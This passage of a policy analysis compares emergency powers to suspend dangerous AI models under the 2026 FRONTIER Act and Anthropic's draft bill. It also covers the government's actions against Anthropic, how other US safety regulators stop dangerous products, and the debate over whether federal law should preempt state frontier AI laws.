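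To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

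Evaluators would register with Commerce and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The draft barred other federal agencies from suspending a model. Hashim reported that it was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk, which would have left the Washington court as the only place to seek an order.

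Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That may explain why the draft was weaker than the framework, but congressional offices had received it as a guide to what the company wanted.

### One suspected danger under both texts

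Suppose Cedar has already released a model when, on day 0, its auditor finds that the model gives untrained people a plausible method for making a dangerous virus more contagious. Two of the auditor's three biologists think the method would work, the third does not, and nobody can safely test it. The auditor concludes that the risk is imminent, but Cedar disagrees and refuses to withdraw the model.

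The table assumes that the auditor reports on day 3, the last day either text allows. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts the same day and Cedar asks for a hearing ten days later. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge takes until day 10 to rule.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | The Secretary suspends the model | Commerce goes to court, and the model stays in use until a judge orders otherwise |
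| Day 45 | The provisional order has three days left. Cedar has had a hearing within Commerce, but no court has reviewed the evidence | If Commerce won, the suspension has ten days left. If it lost, the model is still in use |
| Day 135 | A final order issued on day 48 has three days left, and the Secretary must decide whether to renew it. Cedar may still be waiting for a court ruling | The suspension ended on day 55 unless the court extended it |

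If the auditor and the Secretary had both acted on day 0, the two FRONTIER Act orders would have expired on days 45 and 135.

The proposals differ most on day 3. The opinion of two out of three biologists is probably enough for a preliminary determination, but it might not persuade a judge deciding the matter afresh. If the majority is right, the extra week under Anthropic's draft gives someone time to copy the method, which a later suspension cannot undo. If the third biologist is right, the FRONTIER Act keeps a safe model off the market for more than four months, and no judge can examine the evidence for the first 45 days of the suspension.

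The word "imminent" could decide the case under either text. The danger is arguably present as soon as anyone can ask the model for the method. But a judge might want evidence that someone is preparing an attack, which neither Cedar nor its auditor is likely to have. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending" fits the first interpretation better, because it describes the risk rather than an attack. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a model's availability can make a risk imminent.

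Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that was not certain would have no 72-hour deadline, but it would still have to report to Commerce within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held. The Secretary could then make a preliminary determination without waiting for the auditor to become certain.

### Objections to the draft and Anthropic's reply

Hashim said that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", reached a similar conclusion about the courts. A state that fears a disaster can currently ask its own courts to stop a dangerous activity as a public nuisance. The state might well lose, but the draft would apparently remove that option.

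Calvin also objected that the court had to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The imbalance is limited, because the court would have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe before weighing anything else. But at that stage the clause could only help the developer. A judge who believed that more than 50 people might soon die would still have to consider Cedar's lost sales before blocking the model.

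The weak rules for evaluators make the problem worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If the evaluator found nothing wrong, Commerce would have little to take to court. Anthropic's framework had suggested licensing evaluators and assigning some of them at random, which would have addressed both concerns.

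Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model was substantial, but that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

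Cimino promised to rewrite the limits on state law to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage and casualty thresholds. He promised only to continue the discussion on blocking, which had drawn the strongest complaints.

Anthropic also opposed a stronger power in a Senate bill. In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by the news site Punchbowl that the bill was on hold because of disagreements with the company, which had objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". Anthropic could oppose a permanent power and support a limited one for emergencies without contradicting itself, but the report makes it less likely that the draft's high bar was a mistake.

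Some critics objected to Anthropic's role more than to the details. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused the company of trying to write its own laws. But companies routinely send legislators draft language, and Congress can reject it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company. Hashim did find parts of Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Legislators could adopt those parts without the rules on blocking.

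### What the administration did to Anthropic

Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary government power. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

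The designation rests on procurement law, which lets the government exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. It affected Anthropic's military business, but the public could still buy access to its models. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the action later in March, finding that the company would likely prove the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it published its framework in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

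The June action against Fable 5 came closer to an emergency order. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used export controls to require government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer worldwide to comply. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes that month's measures as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI.

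The government took the models off the market without an agreed standard for doing so, citing a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which lends Anthropic some support, although a jailbreak matters more in a model that is unusually good at hacking. Two weeks later the models were still offline, and the two sides were discussing a common way to judge future jailbreaks.

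The government gave a safety reason for the June action, so these events don't prove that it was a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. But officials had punished the company in March, and it could reasonably doubt their motives in June. It also had little recourse in court, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of agency actions.

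The FRONTIER Act would have entitled Anthropic to written reasons, a hearing within weeks and eventually review by a judge. But the bill bars the government from using other methods only when it is acting on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls, citing concerns about foreign access to American technology. The bill would not affect a dispute over military contracts.

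Anthropic's draft has much the same gap. Cimino said it would not replace "the government's other national security authorities or export controls", so an administration with bad motives could still do what this one did in June, while a conscientious Commerce Secretary facing a real emergency would have to wait for a judge. Congress would better protect companies from abuse by limiting those other powers directly and giving companies a quick way to challenge their use.

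### How other regulators stop dangerous products

Most American safety regulators can act before a court has ruled. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but must then offer the manufacturer a prompt hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this decision and has hardly ever used the power. The best-known case is phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. The secretary suspended its approval in 1977, and a federal court upheld the decision.

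The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft or suspend an airline's certificate at once. An airline that loses its certificate in an emergency can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. The board has five days from the airline's petition to decide whether an emergency exists, and 60 days to decide the whole appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also order a reactor to shut down immediately, as it did in 1987 after learning that operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A plant's owner can ask the commission's judges to lift the immediate effect of an order that lacks "adequate evidence", the same test the FRONTIER Act uses in its hearings.

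Workplace safety law, which Cimino cited, is closer to Anthropic's draft because the Labor Department must ask a court to stop an imminent danger. But the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area without going to a judge. Congress has therefore given officials more direct power where an accident can quickly kill many people, and that kind of danger is a better parallel for frontier AI.

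A regulator with the power to act may still fail to use it. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many foreign regulators had done so.

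A Commerce Secretary could make the same mistake with an AI model, particularly if the White House was worried about falling behind China. The FRONTIER Act requires the auditor to refer an imminent danger but only requires the Secretary to consider an order. State attorneys general can sign up to receive those referrals, and the Act, unlike Anthropic's draft, does not specifically stop states from suspending a model. A state could therefore go to court if the Secretary did nothing, but several states might also stop a safe model.

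### Weighing the two mistakes

The amount of proof needed to justify a suspension depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose again that a 45-day suspension costs the public $450 million and gives the developer enough time to fix any danger. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the smallest that the bills treat as catastrophic, the suspension is worth its cost when the chance of that loss is above 45%. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, a chance of about one in 2,200 is enough.

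Requiring the government to show that disaster was more likely than not would therefore be about right for the smallest catastrophes but far too strict for the largest. But an official could use this reasoning to justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small probability. Since the probabilities would usually be guesses, a secretary who disliked a company could choose a high estimate.

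Raising the burden of proof as a suspension continues would limit both mistakes. An official could stop a model for a few days on credible evidence from an auditor, even if the experts disagreed. To extend the suspension, the government would have to give a judge specific evidence and explain what the developer could do to resume. The FRONTIER Act already requires more from the Secretary for a final order than for a provisional one. Its main fault is that a developer may wait 45 days before any court can consider the evidence, while an airline can get an outside ruling within five days on whether there is an emergency. If a court could review provisional orders within a week, the government could still act on day 3, and it would be much harder to ruin a launch with a baseless order.

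## National law or state law?

Congress and a state legislature can both impose safety duties on the same developer. Since 2025 Congress has argued over whether a federal law should replace the state ones.

### Floors and ceilings

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can say in the act which state laws it overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still set aside a state law when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one, or when Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for the states.

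A federal floor lets states require more. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and California's is more than twice that. A federal ceiling stops states from adding anything. In 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to get people's consent before sending them advertising by email. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most stricter state laws and let companies send such email until the recipient objected.

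Whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling could also decide how quickly a frontier developer must report a serious incident. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 allowed 15 days, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A developer would still have to tell New York within 72 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but could wait 15 days if it were a ceiling.

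### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, because training a different version for each state would be impractical. One large state's rules about training therefore affect customers in every state. An article in Lawfare, written while California was considering SB 1047, argued for this reason that Congress should take the lead and override state laws on model development. Otherwise, California legislators would be deciding which models people in Texas can buy, even though Texans can't vote for them.

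Courts are unlikely to give companies relief from state AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Companies that want relief therefore generally have to get it from Congress.

Supporters of national rules also cite security and expertise. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, only the federal government will have the staff, money and constitutional authority to deal with it. He says it should start building this capacity now because it can't do so in days or months. As an example, he cites Illinois's audit law, which requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules.

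This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not show that Congress should remove the state laws. A federal floor would create a regulator with rule-making powers and access to secrets too, so the case for a ceiling depends on the harm that additional state duties would do. The clearest example is the power to stop a model. If all fifty states had it, the most cautious one could decide for the whole country, probably without seeing the classified evidence.

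### How far the state laws conflict

The three state laws on frontier AI hardly conflict, because no state's main provisions forbid something that another's require. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, describes its precautions in the detail New York requires and hires the auditor Illinois requires will also meet California's main requirements.

The state laws duplicate one another. A developer must deal with several agencies, and each state could fine it separately for concealing the same reportable incident. Suppose complying with each state's law costs a developer $200,000 a year in lawyers and staff. Three states would cost $600,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Fifty states would cost $10 million, or 2%. That would be a nuisance, but much of it would go away if every state accepted the same form.

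Companies have more reason to worry about future laws than current ones, since states could start to demand incompatible tests or set different standards for releasing a model. So far, though, states have favored lighter requirements. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Colorado replaced its controversial law on algorithmic bias with less demanding requirements. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for AI law as a whole, which includes rules on chatbots, hiring and training data, than for the laws on catastrophic risk.

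### The case for leaving states free

States have passed three frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. States can also try different methods. From 2028, Illinois will test whether annual audits by unlicensed firms work, and if they don't, other states can avoid the same mistake.

A weak federal ceiling could also last a long time. More than twenty years after CAN-SPAM, companies can still send Americans advertising email without asking first, and states can't change that rule. Because federal laws have been much harder to pass than state laws, Bullock fears that a federal AI law that was reasonable in 2026 might stay in place after models had outgrown it.

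On the other hand, companies might never support a federal floor, and a bill the industry opposes is harder to pass. Trading some state power for a strong federal regulator could therefore be worthwhile. That depends on how much state power Congress takes and what it provides in return, and both have changed considerably since 2025.

### From a moratorium to a floor

| Proposal | What states would have lost | For how long | What Congress offered instead |
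|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later cut to five | No comparable safety rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No expiry date in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders |
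| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Safety standards or approval before release |

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, though it exempted laws that would make AI easier to use. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Senators shortened the period to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. This proposal would have removed state protections without replacing them, so senators who voted against it may still support other forms of preemption.

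That autumn, Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump's December order to challenge state AI laws in court was a weaker tool, since a president can't override a state law by order alone.

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption in return for real safety rules, and found Lori Trahan. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June 2026. It proposed $100 million a year for CAISI and would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" model development. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) calls this "federalization" of state laws.

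Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalisation and preemption. Trahan's office used the term federalisation for the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, because federal versions would replace them and state attorneys general could help enforce the new standards. The office acknowledged that the draft would also override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

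### Bullock's verdict on the June draft

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. Some commentators thought the clause would override only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock would have considered that a very reasonable trade, but he doubted that courts would read the clause that narrowly.

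The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. A court might apply the clause only to laws that mention these activities, but Bullock thought it would more likely consider what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in 2012. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated their operations. The later pork case had a different outcome partly because no such federal clause was at issue.

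Suppose a state forbids chatbots from giving children instructions for self-harm. If a company can comply by adding a filter after release, the law regulates deployment and would probably survive. If the company can comply only by retraining its model, a court could decide that the law regulates development. For this reason, Bullock considered it uncertain whether Idaho's law on chatbots and children would survive. He thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Other criminal laws would still apply, but few members of Congress would want to defend that result.

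He was more concerned about laws states had not yet written. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, states could not have regulated development until 2029. Models would have continued to improve during those three years, which is a long time in AI. Newsom's November proposals are good evidence that this would have mattered, because the draft would probably have blocked both his baseline standards and his tests during training.

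The federal side of the trade was also uncertain. Roll Call reported that the draft would have ended CAISI's authority three years after enactment. If Congress had failed to renew it, states could have regulated again, but there would have been no federal regulator. Bullock doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the new duties a priority, but he still thought the legal powers were worth creating in case a later administration, or a frightened one, wanted to use them.

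### Reactions and revisions

Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the draft appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum. The Tech Oversight Project, another group critical of the industry, made the same complaint, according to the Washington Examiner. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

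Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that no rival bill came closer, a fair point in June that would be harder to argue in December.

Industry was more favourable. NetChoice generally supported the effort, despite its complaint about audits. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* described the draft as largely preserving state authority over how people use AI. The sponsors intended this, but Bullock's chatbot example shows how hard it is to separate use from development.

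The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. The clause in July's FRONTIER Act covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally, protect minors, govern the state's own purchases, or regulate how people deploy and use AI. This comes close to the trade Bullock had said he would accept. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called the new bill by far the best AI safety bill in Congress. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill.

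Even the narrower clause is unclear about existing state laws. The summary says that states could not impose "new" obligations, but it also names the three existing laws as the clause's targets. Congress should say what happens to them. The bill also covers different companies than the state laws do. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would be "large" under the state laws if its model was above the compute threshold, but it would fall into the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. If the bill overrode the state laws, this company would no longer need a safety framework or an annual audit, while a well-funded developer with little revenue would gain duties.

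The two bills of early December, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Hashim and colleagues, so they would set a federal minimum. This avoids locking in a weak standard, but it also gives companies less reason to support the bills, which would impose heavier duties than the June draft.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the states

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's audit law, but they disagree about what Congress should do with state laws. OpenAI has long preferred national rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect companies from state regulation if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. By June 2026 it accepted that federal rules should be binding. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduced with comments, called for "reverse federalism".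 States would first develop similar laws, and Congress would then adopt their common features and stop states from separately regulating "the same frontier safety risks".

The blueprint would also require testing by CAISI before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. OpenAI's plan has the advantage of using rules that legislators have already debated and companies can already follow. However, companies helped to keep those rules modest, so a ceiling at that level would make their success in the states permanent.

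The Institute worried mainly that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working standards, developers could spend years under neither system. California's law is already in force, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control. The Institute also expected years of litigation over which risks were "the same". It cited a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule took effect.

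Anthropic has instead supported a series of state laws. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025, and the company endorsed California's SB 53 that September. It later welcomed New York's act, which required faster incident reports, and then backed Illinois's law, which added audits. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Each state law gave the next legislature something to build on and raised the standard a federal replacement would have to meet.

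This approach also suits Anthropic's business. A company that already publishes detailed safety plans has less to change than a rival that doesn't, and customers may value the reputation it gains. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that would have limited what states could do about catastrophic risk. The draft also made critics doubt how firmly Anthropic would defend state laws once it could help write the federal one.

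### Why Congress has passed nothing

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can usually pass one alone. Trump wants Congress to override state laws but does not want a new regulator. Many Democrats want a regulator and refuse to give up state laws in exchange for a weak regulator. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

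Senators came closest to an agreement in September 2026, when John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their duty-of-care bill. Stan reported that the bill would also override state AI laws. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. By the next day, they were again divided over how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

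Trump made agreement harder by calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators who supported a bill would therefore have had to oppose their own president a few weeks before an election, without knowing whether the House would vote on it. Thune continued to work with Klobuchar but was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction".

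By 16 September, Congress had also almost run out of time to act before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that".

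Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill that day, but Warner promised to keep pushing for it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Republicans who disliked regulation could cite the White House accord, signed the same day, as an alternative to a law. Anthropic's objections to the Thune–Klobuchar bill show that some opponents wanted some rules.

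Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, which makes another broad moratorium much less likely. Republicans put the 2025 moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans will no longer have that majority. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, so a bill that overrides state laws will probably have to offer more in return.

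The new majority still can't impose its own bill, because it will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will expire when its term ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January.
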